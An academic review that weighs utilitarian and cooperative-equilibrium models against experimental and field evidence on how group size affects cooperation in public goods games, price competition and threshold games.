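Barcelo and Capraro ask how fast the benefit must grow with the group for the effect of size to turn from negative to positive, and the answer differs greatly between models. In the cooperative equilibrium, a player expects (1 − γ)/γ people to leave. If the total value of a contribution grows more slowly than the group, γ shrinks towards zero, this number keeps rising and cooperation eventually collapses. In the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model, the threshold in a large group is close to one divided by the total value of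 a contributed unit, so any substantial growth in that value encourages giving.

An experiment could test this difference. Suppose each cent contributed is worth 3.2 cents in total to a group of four, and 12 cents in total to a group of forty. The cooperative equilibrium predicts that contributions will fall from 75 percent of the endowment to 3 percent. In the Charness–Rabin model, the weight required for a player to contribute drops from 0.083 to 0.060, so contributions should rise slightly.

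Testing more than two group sizes would also help, because two sizes can show whether cooperation rises or falls, but not at which sizes it changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative equilibrium predicts that the whole fall in cooperation happens between two and four players, while the Fehr–Schmidt threshold continues to rise, from 0.50 with four players to 0.77 with eleven. Groups of three, four and five would therefore be more informative than a group of eleven. Barcelo and Capraro cite one experiment with such groups. In that experiment, a repeated game, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five didn't differ detectably.

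### Price competition among sellers

Firms that sell identical products face a social dilemma. In Bertrand competition, where customers buy only at the lowest price, the firms earn the most as a group if they all charge the highest possible price, H, but each is tempted to undercut the others.

With N sellers, one who undercuts by one unit gains H − 1 − H/N and risks losing H/N, so the leaving probability is

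τ = 1 − H / ((H − 1)N),

and the predicted price is H(1 − τ)^(N−1), or the lowest price allowed if that is higher. More sellers make each one more likely to undercut, because each one's share of the joint profit is smaller. They also make it less likely that nobody will, so the predicted price falls steeply.

Treating one departure from cooperation as the loss of everything is accurate in this game, because a single seller who undercuts the others leaves them with nothing. In a group of eleven, by contrast, a single defector reduces each cooperator's benefit by only a tenth.

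Experimental results match the predicted direction. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists five studies from 1963 to 2012 that found less competition and higher profits under Bertrand competition with two sellers than with more. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier market experiments and ran two of their own, with 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion, in which sellers limit competition without an explicit agreement, declined from two sellers to three and again from three to four.

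Barcelo and Capraro acknowledge that the price experiments they cite are repeated games, which makes the experiments weaker support than they seem. Fear of retaliation may have kept prices high, perhaps most easily when there were only two sellers. A one-shot model can therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly even if the effect has a different cause.

Concern for the total payoff does little to prevent undercutting. When a seller charges 99 instead of 100, the sellers' total falls by only 1, because the undercutter gains nearly everything the others lose. To keep the price at 100, a seller would need a group weight of 0.98 with two sellers and 0.99 with four. Concern for the worst-off seller deters undercutting more. Under the full Charness–Rabin function with δ at 0.5, a seller would need a weight of 0.66 with two sellers and 0.85 with four, so the function predicts that cooperation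 will decline as the number of sellers grows.

Capraro and Halpern treat it as established that sellers cooperate less when the price floor, the lowest price they may charge, is higher. They note that the cooperative equilibrium fails to predict this, but say the full Charness–Rabin model does predict it, assuming that sellers expect each other to charge either the highest price or the floor.

The formula shows why the cooperative equilibrium fails. The price floor doesn't affect the leaving probability, because an undercut seller earns nothing whether the floor is 2 or 20. The floor changes the forecast for the selfish plan, in which all sellers charge the floor and share the sale, but the model uses that forecast only to see which plan is better. With two sellers and a highest price of 100, the predicted price stays at about 50 until the floor exceeds that. With three sellers, raising the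 floor from 2 to 20 would raise the predicted price from 11 to 20.

Real sellers seem to respond to a higher price floor even before charging the floor price becomes their best plan. A seller who fears being undercut can charge the floor price to be sure of at least a share of the sale, and that share is worth more when the floor is higher. In the experiment that Capraro and Halpern cite, raising the floor lowered profits when there were two sellers, but not when there were four. A model of random errors could explain why sellers charged more than a low floor, but not why two sellers earned less when the floor was higher. Adding errors alone to the cooperative equilibrium is therefore unlikely to fix this prediction.

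## Do people stop contributing when more contributions add nothing?

In the public goods games described so far, each contribution adds as much as the one before, but many real public goods stop growing at some point. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood for the victims of an attack. Each of the first 50 litres may save a life, but any further litre helps nobody.

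Games in which contributions stop benefiting the group past a certain point are a good test of utilitarian models. Someone who gives out of habit or duty may continue past that point, but someone who cares about the group's total payoff should stop, since another contribution would lower their own payoff without raising anyone else's.

Capraro and Barcelo designed one in which each person joins either Group A, which means cooperating, or Group B, which means defecting. The payoffs, in cents, depend on how many people cooperate:

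| Number of cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 |
| More than 10 | 50 | 60 |

With up to ten cooperators, this is a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. A cooperator gives up 10 cents and adds 5 cents to everyone's payoff, including their own. An eleventh cooperator also gives up 10 cents but adds nothing. Defecting always pays more, by 5 cents if fewer than ten others cooperate and by 10 cents otherwise.

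A group of a hundred earns $10 in total if nobody cooperates, $59 if exactly ten people do, and $50 if everyone does. Capraro and Barcelo expected cooperation to rise with group size up to ten players, as it does in the linear game, and then to fall.

### A fast rise and a slow fall

The participants were 1,195 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were each paid 20 cents for taking part. Everyone read the same rules and then learned the size of their group, which was 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100. About a hundred people played at each size, and nobody played at more than one.

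Unlike in their earlier experiments, Capraro and Barcelo didn't check whether participants understood the game. They reasoned that a general question would have no single answer, because the best choice for the group depends on what the others do, and that questions about particular cases might steer people's choices.

Cooperation rose by 1.9 percentage points per additional person between groups of three and fifteen, or about 23 points in total. It then fell by 0.18 points per additional person up to groups of a hundred, or about 15 points. The approximate levels can be inferred from the reported slopes and p-values, because the spread of yes-or-no choices depends on the share of people who choose yes. By this estimate, cooperation was roughly 40 percent in groups of three, 60 percent in groups of fifteen and 40 percent in groups of a hundred.

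The rise is well established, but the p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence for the fall. Capraro and Barcelo fitted one line up to fifteen players and another from fifteen onwards, and they chose fifteen because cooperation was highest there. The highest of twelve noisy rates is probably high partly by luck, and because both lines include it, any such luck makes both slopes steeper. If the true rate at fifteen were 10 points lower, the fitted fall would shrink by about a quarter and would probably still be statistically significant, but only just. A single curve fitted to all twelve group sizes gave no significant result.

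Some participants may have chosen at random because they didn't understand the rules. Capraro and Barcelo point out that if such choices are equally common at every group size, they flatten the curve relating contributions to group size but can't create one.

Capraro and Barcelo conclude from these results that utilitarian models describe cooperation well qualitatively. They were puzzled that more people cooperated in groups of fifteen than in groups of ten, because they say the models predict that cooperation starts to fall after ten players. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, which at these sample sizes corresponds to a gap of roughly 12 or 13 percentage points.

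They suggest that the difference may be a fluke, or that some people may be "inverse conditional cooperators", who cooperate only if few others do. If such people expected cooperation to drop quickly in groups larger than ten, they would be more willing to cooperate in a group of fifteen than in one of ten.

### Why the peak comes late

Many people defect, which largely resolves the puzzle. In a group of fifteen where half cooperate, a player can expect seven others to do so. That is below the limit, so another contribution will probably add something.

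For the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model, this can be made exact. Let P be the chance that fewer than ten of the other players cooperate. Cooperating then costs 10 − 5P cents on average and brings the others 5(N − 1)P cents between them, so a player cooperates when

w ≥ (2 − P) / ((N − 1)P).

In groups of up to ten, P is 1 and the threshold is 1/(N − 1), as in the linear game. It falls from 0.50 with three players to 0.11 with ten. In a group of fifteen where each of the others cooperates with probability one half, P drops to 0.91, but more people benefit, so the threshold is lower still, at 0.09. Cooperation should therefore peak at about fourteen or fifteen players. A peak at ten would make sense only if players expected nearly everyone to cooperate.

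Inverse conditional cooperators fit the utilitarian explanation, because in this game anyone who cares about the total should cooperate when few others do and stop when ten others already have. However, the opposite behaviour, conditional cooperation, seems to be much more common. It means cooperating if and only if others do, and *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2025) describes it as the most common behaviour in social dilemmas.

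### How many people should cooperate in a large group?

The slow fall is much harder to explain than the late peak. Suppose first that players care only about the group's total, which means that w is 1, and that they know how likely the others are to cooperate. A contribution then adds 5N cents to the total if fewer than ten others cooperate, and costs 10 cents either way. The player is indifferent when

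P = 2/N.

If others cooperate less often than this requires, everyone who cares only about the total wants to cooperate. If they cooperate more often, everyone wants to defect. When all players use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to cooperate with the probability that makes them indifferent. Capraro and Barcelo don't calculate it, but it follows from the binomial distribution:

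| Players | Chance that each player cooperates | Expected number of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% | all |
| 15 | 80% | 12 |
| 20 | 64% | 13 |
| 50 | 31% | 15 |
| 100 | 17% | 17 |

The expected number of cooperators is more than ten because falling short costs the group more than overshooting. In a group of a hundred, an eleventh cooperator wastes 10 cents, but having only nine cooperators instead of ten costs the group $4.90.

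These rates are also the highest the model allows in any population whose members know the cooperation rate. A player with a lower weight needs a larger P before cooperating, and P is larger only when fewer people cooperate. The weight makes little difference in a large group. If everyone in a group of a hundred had a w of 0.25, about 15 percent would cooperate, compared with 17 percent if they cared only about the total.

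About 40 percent of people cooperated in the groups of a hundred. That is around thirty more cooperators than the group could use, each giving up 10 cents without benefiting anyone. Cooperation was about 15 percentage points lower in groups of a hundred than in groups of fifteen, whereas purely utilitarian players would have cooperated 63 points less.

Random choices could in principle hide a steeper fall, but a utilitarian model would then explain hardly any of the behaviour. If 40 percent of people cooperate in a group of a hundred, ten cooperators are practically guaranteed, so no one who cares about the total and knows this rate should cooperate. All the cooperation would have to come from people choosing at random. Since they cooperate half the time, they would have to make up four fifths of the participants.

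### What if players don't know how many others will cooperate?

People who play once and have never seen the results can't know the cooperation rate. This uncertainty matters a lot in large groups, because even a small chance that the group falls short makes contributing worthwhile. In a group of a hundred, a player who thinks all cooperation rates from zero to 60 percent are equally likely sees a one-in-six chance that fewer than ten others will cooperate. If fewer than ten do, the player's contribution gives the other ninety-nine people $4.95 in total.

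The weight a player needs in order to cooperate, under three different beliefs about the others, is:

| Players | Each other player cooperates with probability one half | Any share from 0 to 60% equally likely | Any share from 0 to 100% equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 50 | above 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
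| 100 | above 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

A threshold above 1 means nobody should cooperate. With the belief in the second column, cooperation should rise until about fifteen players and then collapse between twenty and thirty. With either of the vaguer beliefs, the threshold falls quickly in small groups and rises very slowly in large ones, which matches the fast rise and slow fall in cooperation that Capraro and Barcelo found. With the belief in the third column, cooperation should also peak late.

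Beliefs that aren't absurd can therefore explain most of the gap. But nobody asked the participants what they expected, and it isn't hard to find beliefs that fit a curve after seeing it. Capraro and Barcelo acknowledge that the speed of the decline depends on how much people care about the group and on what they believe about others. Depending on these two factors, the Charness–Rabin model is compatible with a sudden collapse, a slow decline or no visible decline, so the slow decline they observed is only weak evidence for it.

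Vague beliefs also don't explain why groups of three and groups of a hundred cooperated at about the same rate in the experiment. The threshold is 0.50 in a group of three and no more than 0.19 in a group of a hundred, so the larger group should cooperate considerably more. A better test would ask people how many others they expect to cooperate, or tell them how many already have. If someone who knows that twenty others have cooperated still gives up 10 cents, concern for the total can't be the reason.

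### Where the cooperative equilibrium doesn't apply

Capraro and Barcelo say that the cooperative equilibrium also predicts the curve, and refer to their earlier article for the details. In groups of up to ten, the limit has no effect, so the formula for the public goods game applies. It predicts that cooperation rises from zero in groups of three to 26 percent in groups of ten. Observed cooperation also rises, but the prediction for groups of three is about 40 percentage points too low.

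The model, as defined, makes no prediction for larger groups, because the game isn't highly symmetric in Barcelo and Capraro's sense. The total payoff is highest when exactly ten people cooperate and the rest defect, not when everyone does the same thing. There are 3,003 ways to choose the ten in a group of fifteen, and about 17 trillion in a group of a hundred. The joint plan would have to specify who cooperates, and players who can't communicate have no way to agree on that.

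The volunteer's dilemma falls outside the model for the same reason. Bolle and Spiller tested and rejected one natural way to fix this, which is to assume that people settle on an equilibrium that is best for the group. They tested it in a related kind of game, in which a public good is produced only if enough players support it.

The curve in the earlier article is for a different game. In that game, the total value of a contribution grows with group size up to a limit and then stays fixed, so each person's share shrinks as the group grows further. A contribution never becomes worthless, so full cooperation remains the single best outcome and the theorems apply. With a marginal return of 0.5 up to ten players, the model predicts that cooperation will fall from 26 percent in groups of ten to 11 percent in groups of twelve and zero in groups of fifteen.

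One could also apply the procedure to the game people actually played by treating full cooperation as the joint plan, even though it isn't the best outcome. With more than ten players, someone who leaves the plan gains 10 cents if the others stay and loses 40 if they leave too, so the probability of leaving is one fifth. The forecast for the joint plan is then 9.8 cents in a group of eleven and lower in larger groups. Mutual defection gives 10 cents, so predicted cooperation would be zero in groups of eleven or more.

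Both versions therefore predict no cooperation in groups of fifteen, where cooperation was highest. The cooperative equilibrium correctly predicts that cooperation rises and then falls, but it matches the data in few other ways.

### The same people in groups of different sizes

Pereda and colleagues ran what appears to be the only direct follow-up. They wanted to see whether the peak moves when the limit does, and how individuals' choices change with group size. Each participant played in eight different group sizes, with a limit of ten useful contributions for half of the participants and twenty for the other half.

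Two hundred Spanish volunteers signed up to play online once every two weeks between October 2017 and February 2018. The group size fell by 5 each session, from 40 to 5. Nobody learned any results until the end. An internet fault interrupted the session with groups of 30, so the main analysis leaves it out. Of the 163 people who took part in the first session, 107 completed the experiment.

Pereda and colleagues list the choices of everyone who finished, from which one can count the cooperators at each size:

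| Players | Limit of 10 (56 people) | Limit of 20 (51 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 27% | 24% |
| 15 | 23% | 24% |
| 20 | 29% | 25% |
| 25 | 32% | 33% |
| 35 | 30% | 33% |
| 40 | 34% | 35% |

Cooperation rose with group size (p = 0.014) and showed no sign of falling in larger groups. The limit made no detectable difference (p = 0.82). About half of the participants defected every time, and just under a tenth always cooperated.

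Most of these groups were unlikely to reach their limit, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems against models in which people care about the total. With about a third of people cooperating, a group of 25 has about eight cooperators on average. A limit of ten therefore matters mainly in groups of 35 and 40, and a limit of twenty hardly matters at all. As long as a group is unlikely to reach its limit, someone who cares about the total has more reason to cooperate the larger the group is, as in the linear game.

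The groups of 40 are the exception. Players who knew the cooperation rate would need a group weight of about 0.48 to cooperate with a limit of ten, but only about 0.03 with a limit of twenty. Many more people should therefore have cooperated under the higher limit, yet the rates were 34 and 35 percent. With only about fifty people under each limit, the true difference could be nearly 20 percentage points. The predicted difference would also be smaller if players were unsure how many others would cooperate, as in the 2015 experiment.

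Pereda and colleagues' payment scheme may have reduced cooperation throughout. Besides converting points into money, they entered the highest-scoring quarter of participants under each limit into a lottery for €50. Defectors always score more than the cooperators in their own group, so the lottery gave people an extra incentive to defect. This could be one reason cooperation was lower than in the American experiment.

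The rise in cooperation with group size is open to doubt because everyone played in the large groups first. If people cooperated less as the months went by, the data would look the same. Of the twelve participants who changed their choice only once, eight went from cooperating to defecting. Those eight may have been responding to the smaller groups, or they may have lost interest in cooperating.

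The numbers are also small. Seventeen people cooperated in the group of 40 but not in the group of 5, while seven did the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 percent of the time. The interrupted session shows roughly how much choices vary for no obvious reason. Of the 73 people in the main sample who managed to play it, 21 cooperated in groups of 35, 15 in groups of 30 and 20 in groups of 25.

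The dropouts are less of a concern than their number suggests. The main analysis follows the same 107 people throughout, so changes in who took part can't have produced the rise. People who later dropped out had cooperated at about the same rate as those who stayed, so there is no sign that the most cooperative participants left, although with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

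Pereda and colleagues offer several reasons why they found no peak. The cooperation rate for groups of fifteen in the 2015 experiment was unusually high and may be an outlier. Without it, cooperation has a broad peak at around 25 players, then declines so gradually that the decline would show only in groups of about a hundred. With a limit of twenty, the peak might lie beyond 40 players, the largest group size in their experiment. This is plausible and agrees with the calculation above, in which the peak depends on when the expected number of cooperators reaches the limit. If a quarter of people cooperate, that happens in groups of about 40 when the limit is ten, and in groups of about 80 when it is twenty.

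They also suggest that people like to be consistent. A peak requires some individuals to switch from defecting to cooperating and back as group size changes, and people may be reluctant to do this when they remember their earlier choices. Fourteen participants did switch twice. Eight cooperated only in middle-sized groups and six defected only in those groups, which is about what one would expect if people ignored the limit.

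Pereda and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperative equilibrium may describe their participants' behaviour poorly, but add that this wouldn't explain why the two experiments disagree. Neither experiment is large enough to settle where the peak lies. To settle this, a larger experiment would need separate participants for each group size, like the first, and at least two different limits, like the second.

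### Middle-sized groups outside the laboratory

These experiments were motivated partly by field studies in which middle-sized groups cooperated most. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, studied the Wolong Nature Reserve in China. From 2001 the reserve paid households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. Its officials assigned each parcel to between one and sixteen households, which couldn't choose their parcel or their partners. If inspectors found illegal logging that a group hadn't reported, every household in the group lost part of its payment.

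In a sample of 156 households, those in groups of eight or nine worked the most, about nine days a year each. Satellite maps of 151 parcels showed a similar pattern. Forest cover grew most, by about 16 percent between 2001 and 2007, where nine households shared the monitoring.

Barcelo and Capraro cite the Wolong reserve as a real case of a public good with a limit, but Yang and colleagues explain the peak differently. They find that larger groups have more free riders but are also more likely to punish free riding, which reduces it. Middle-sized groups do best because the two effects balance there. Players in an anonymous one-shot game can't punish anyone, so punishment can't explain Capraro and Barcelo's curve, and the curve is weak evidence about why Wolong's households behaved as they did. Capraro and Barcelo accept that enforcement within groups may matter in the field.

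The field evidence also has gaps. Officials didn't assign group sizes at random, and they gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more. Yang and colleagues checked that neither distance nor pay could explain the peak, but they could test only for differences they had measured. The peak at eight or nine households also comes from a narrow range of group sizes, since no group had more than sixteen.

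Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* describes evidence covering a much longer period, from hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that managed forests and pastures in common. Between the 13th and 19th centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed about the same size because communities that grew too large split up. This suggests that large groups had become hard to run, but it doesn't show whether their members had stopped contributing because further contributions added nothing or because it had become easier to leave the work to others.

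## Do large groups free ride when each contribution makes little difference?

In the games with a limit, extra contributions eventually add nothing. A more common worry about large groups is that each contribution adds too little for anyone to notice. Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He thought that in a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to pay for it alone, and members who know each other can put pressure on anyone who holds back. Large groups have neither advantage, so he concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest" (quoted in Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019, *Public good provision by large groups*).

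Olson applied this even to altruists. Someone who fights a flood with a pail, he wrote, looks more like a crank than a saint.

Unlike Olson's altruist, who looks at the benefit to each person, a player who gives weight to the group's total payoff adds up the benefits to everyone. Suppose the marginal return γ is 0.04 in a group of a hundred. Giving a euro costs the giver 96 cents and brings each of the other ninety-nine people 4 cents, which few of them would miss, but together they gain €3.96. In the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model, a weight of about 0.24 is enough to make giving worthwhile, however small each person's share of the benefit.

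### Groups of up to a hundred in the laboratory

Small groups can't test Olson's argument properly, because γ has to be above 1/N, which is 0.25 in a group of four. Weimann and colleagues needed much larger groups to test much lower returns, so they connected laboratories in four German cities over the internet. A silent video link let participants see that the others were real.

More than 5,000 people took part. Each received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, stayed in the same group throughout and learned the group's average contribution after every round. Eight groups played each version of the game. Groups of eight gave about as much when their members all sat in one laboratory as when they were spread over four laboratories, so connecting the laboratories probably didn't affect behaviour.

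The table lists the versions by the group weight that the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model requires for contributing. Contributions are shares of the endowment.

| Players | γ | w needed | γ − 1/N | First round | Tenth round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.003 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.007 | 26% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.010 | 25% | 5% | 12% |
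| 40 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.015 | 35% | 5% | 16% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.027 | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.023 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 36% | 7% | 19% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.043 | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.087 | 37% | 15% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 39% | 8% | 23% |
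| 40 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 42% | 18% | 31% |

Groups of a hundred with a return of 0.04 gave nearly as much as groups of eight with a return of 0.25, and the difference was not statistically significant. This contradicts the hypothesis that Weimann and colleagues take from Olson, that large groups are unlikely to provide a public good when γ is close to zero. But with a return of 0.02, large groups gave only about half as much as the groups of eight, and almost nothing by the tenth round. Contributions in the small groups also fell steeply, so the results support Olson's pessimism about lasting provision better than his prediction about large groups in particular.

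The experiment also made the benefit easier to see than it usually is outside the laboratory. The instructions for groups of a hundred with a return of 0.02 explained that each cent contributed would earn the group 2 cents in total, so participants didn't have to add up the individual gains.

### What the two models predict for these groups

The cooperative equilibrium predicts no contributions in any of the thirteen versions. With a return (γ) of 0.04 and a hundred players, each of the others has a 0.24 probability of leaving the joint plan, so a player expects 24 of them to leave. The chance that none will is about one in a trillion, and the model treats a single departure as if everyone had left. Adding players wouldn't raise the predicted contributions, because the limit for large groups depends only on γ. For the model to predict that a very large group gives a quarter of its money,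 γ would have to be about 0.42, roughly ten times the return in this experiment.

This is the hardest result for the cooperative equilibrium to explain. The model predicts zero contributions in every case, so it is wrong by 25 to 42 percentage points in every first round and misses the effect of γ. If each departure removed only one contribution, the prediction for a hundred players with a return of 0.04 would rise to 68 percent, but the predictions in the first five rows of the table would still be zero.

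The Charness–Rabin thresholds predict contributions much better. The correlation between the weight needed and the average first contribution is −0.86, so groups tended to give more where the model requires less concern for others. In the top three rows, groups of 20, 30 and 60 have almost the same threshold and gave almost the same amount.

Weimann and colleagues stress that γ had a strong effect and group size a weak one. In groups of 60 and 100, doubling γ from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions over all rounds by about 9 percentage points, while going from 60 to 100 players raised them by between 2 and 3. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because doubling γ halves the threshold, while going from 60 to 100 players cuts it by only 40 percent. In the first round, γ had an effect of about 8 points. If equal proportional cuts had equal effects, this would imply a size effect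 of about 6. The actual effect was close to 5, so the model overstates the effect of size only in the later rounds.

Contribution levels fit the model less well. People initially gave a quarter of their money even when contributing required a weight of 0.83 on the group's total payoff, although few people would pay 83 cents for strangers to gain a euro between them. Putting the weight on the group's average payoff makes this problem worse, because players in groups of a hundred would then need a weight of at least 0.97 to contribute.

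A correlation with the threshold is also weak evidence about motives. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, considered a player who contributes in the hope that others will follow. They asked how much each of the others must give, for each unit the player gives, to leave the player no worse off than if nobody contributed. This amount equals the Charness–Rabin threshold. Someone who cares only about their own earnings, but hopes to encourage others, would therefore respond to γ and group size in much the same way as someone with a group weight.

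*One, two, many* (2016) tested more directly whether people add up small effects on many others. Participants decided whether to provide a good that benefited themselves or one other person at a cost to a group of payers, which varied in size. People provided the good even when there were so many payers that the total cost far exceeded the benefit. People may respond to a total when the instructions state it, as in the German experiment, but not work it out for themselves.

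### Is the gain from cooperating easy to see?

Weimann and colleagues attribute their results to how easily people can see the advantage of mutual cooperation. They measure this by how far γ exceeds 1/N, the return above which contributing benefits the group. When the difference is small, people may not realise that everyone would gain if all contributed, or may doubt that others realise it. Conditional cooperators would then contribute less. Once the gain is obvious, increasing it further should have little effect on contributions.

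They formed this hypothesis after the first five versions and tested it with eight new ones. In eight of twelve regressions, the distance and its square explained contributions better than γ, group size or any other measure they tried.

One of the rival measures was the minimal profitable coalition, the share of the group who must contribute for the contributors to do as well as if nobody contributed. This share is 1/(γN), or 25 percent for a hundred players with a return of 0.04, compared with a Charness–Rabin threshold of 0.24. The two are nearly the same in all the large groups, so the comparison also tests the utilitarian model. The coalition share did best in the two regressions on individuals' first contributions, which are the closest the experiment comes to one-shot play. This result isn't settled, because an earlier analysis of much the same data favoured the distance for first contributions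 too.

Two comparisons show where the explanations disagree:

- Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 have the same distance, but the smaller groups need a weight of 0.82 and the larger ones 0.49. The larger groups gave 7 points more in the first round, as the threshold predicts, but only about 1 point more over all ten rounds.
- Groups of 8 with a return of 0.25 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 have similar thresholds but very different distances. The smaller groups gave 10 points more in the first round and 14 points more overall, as the distance predicts.

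Both first-round gaps are about as large as chance could plausibly produce, so the first round doesn't favour either explanation. Over all ten rounds, the distance is clearly the better explanation.

The distance also equals the amount that one contributed unit adds to the group's *average* payoff. Contributions could therefore follow the distance because people care about the average, although they would have to give it the implausibly high weights described above. Weimann and colleagues didn't measure how well participants understood the gain from cooperating, so their evidence that the formula works is stronger than their evidence for why it works.

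### Larger groups when the return is high

The utilitarian prediction that larger groups contribute more fits less well when returns are higher. Isaac and colleagues ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. With a γ of 0.3, average contributions were 18, 26, 44 and 40 percent, so the two larger groups gave about twice as much as the two smaller ones. With a γ of 0.75, average contributions were 43, 44, 39 and 38 percent and did not differ significantly.

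These figures partly reflect attendance. Most of the experiments lasted for weeks, paid in course credit and counted students who didn't log in as contributing nothing. In the groups of a hundred, about 40 percent of students were absent in each of the later rounds, which may account for most of the apparent free riding. In groups of four with the low return, absences reached 60 percent, so they could explain part of the effect of size. But they can't explain all the cooperation in large groups, because three groups of forty that played for cash in a single session contributed even more.

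Concern for the total could explain why group size matters at a return of 0.3 but not at 0.75, although Weimann and colleagues argue that it can't, since a larger group raises the value of a contribution in both cases. Going from 4 to 10 players lowers the threshold weight from 0.78 to 0.26 at the low return, but only from 0.11 to 0.04 at the high one. If few people have a weight between 0.04 and 0.11, the model predicts hardly any change at the high return. But about half of Bruhin and colleagues' students, the moderate altruists, had weights in or near this range.

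Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, provide a sharper test. They had 364 students at the University of Nottingham play for ten rounds in fixed groups:

| γ | Players | w needed | Cooperative equilibrium | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.33 | 0% | 52% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.33 | 50% | 77% | 72% |
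| 0.75 | 3 | 0.17 | 63% | 71% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 67% | 74% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.05 | 70% | 77% | 49% |

Larger groups gave more when the return was low and less when it was high. At the high return, the gap grew over the rounds because cooperation declined faster in larger groups. In the first round, group size made no detectable difference.

The second and third rows are the hardest for the one-parameter Charness–Rabin model to explain. Contributing requires a weight of one third in both games, and a token kept was worth the same amount of money in each. If the two sets of students had the same spread of weights, they should have given about the same in the first round, but one gave 52 percent and the other 77 percent. The full Charness–Rabin function can at least predict the direction of the difference. If players care as much about the lowest payoff as about the total (δ = 0.5),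 and at least one other player contributes everything, the weight needed to contribute is 0.45 in the groups of eight and 0.29 in the pairs.

The cooperative equilibrium seems to work only where cooperation is already easy. In the bottom three rows, its predictions are within 8 points of the first-round averages. It predicts that contributions barely change with group size once γ is high and there are at least three players. With the low return, it predicts that people will give nothing, but they gave about half.

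### Who contributes more in a larger group?

The Charness–Rabin model's all-or-nothing threshold implies that larger groups should have fewer free riders. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, tested 1,110 people from the general population in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with a γ of 0.3. The share of free riders didn't change with group size, but those who did contribute gave more in larger groups, and a tenfold increase in size raised efficiency by 10 percent.

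Even this difference appeared only when the game was repeated. Initial contributions were similar, although the threshold falls from 0.26 with ten players to 0.02 with a hundred. Barcelo and Capraro's one-shot game, where groups of 40 gave far more than groups of 4, looks like an exception. Its threshold started somewhat higher, at 0.33, but that small difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap in results.

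Diederich and colleagues also asked participants what they expected, and participants persistently believed that larger groups would have more free riders. In the cooperative equilibrium with a fixed γ, players instead think each of the others is *less* likely to leave in a larger group. The finding contradicts the forecasts at the centre of the model, on which direct evidence is rare.

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) compared a group of about a hundred with a group of nearly a thousand. γ was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one, so a contributed point was worth about ten points to the group in both cases. The Spanish volunteers made one decision a day for fourteen days, and average contributions in the two groups were practically indistinguishable. Olson's argument predicts a difference, because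 a hundredth of a point is surely too little for anyone to notice. The Charness–Rabin model predicts almost none, because the threshold is about 0.1 in both groups. The cooperative equilibrium also predicts no difference, but only because it predicts that nobody contributes in either group. In fact, people gave nearly half of their points in the first round.

This is the best result for the idea that people respond to the total benefit, though there was only one group of each size. It also fits *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), which found that groups of 10 did worse than groups of 4 when γ was lower in the larger groups. With so few people, lowering γ noticeably increases the cost of contributing as well as spreading the benefit more thinly. Moving from 4 players with a γ of 0.75 to 10 players with a γ of 0.3 keeps the total value of a contribution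 the same, but raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.26. In groups of a hundred or a thousand, contributors already get almost nothing back, so lowering γ further hardly changes their costs.

### What repetition and feedback add

Apart from Barcelo and Capraro's game, all these experiments were repeated, while the models describe a single decision. Even in the first round, people may contribute partly to influence others. In *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014) had one group of 30 play with a γ of 0.06 without learning what the others gave. Contributions in this group fell from 32 percent of the endowment to 17 percent, compared with a fall from 40 percent to 5 percent in groups that got feedback.

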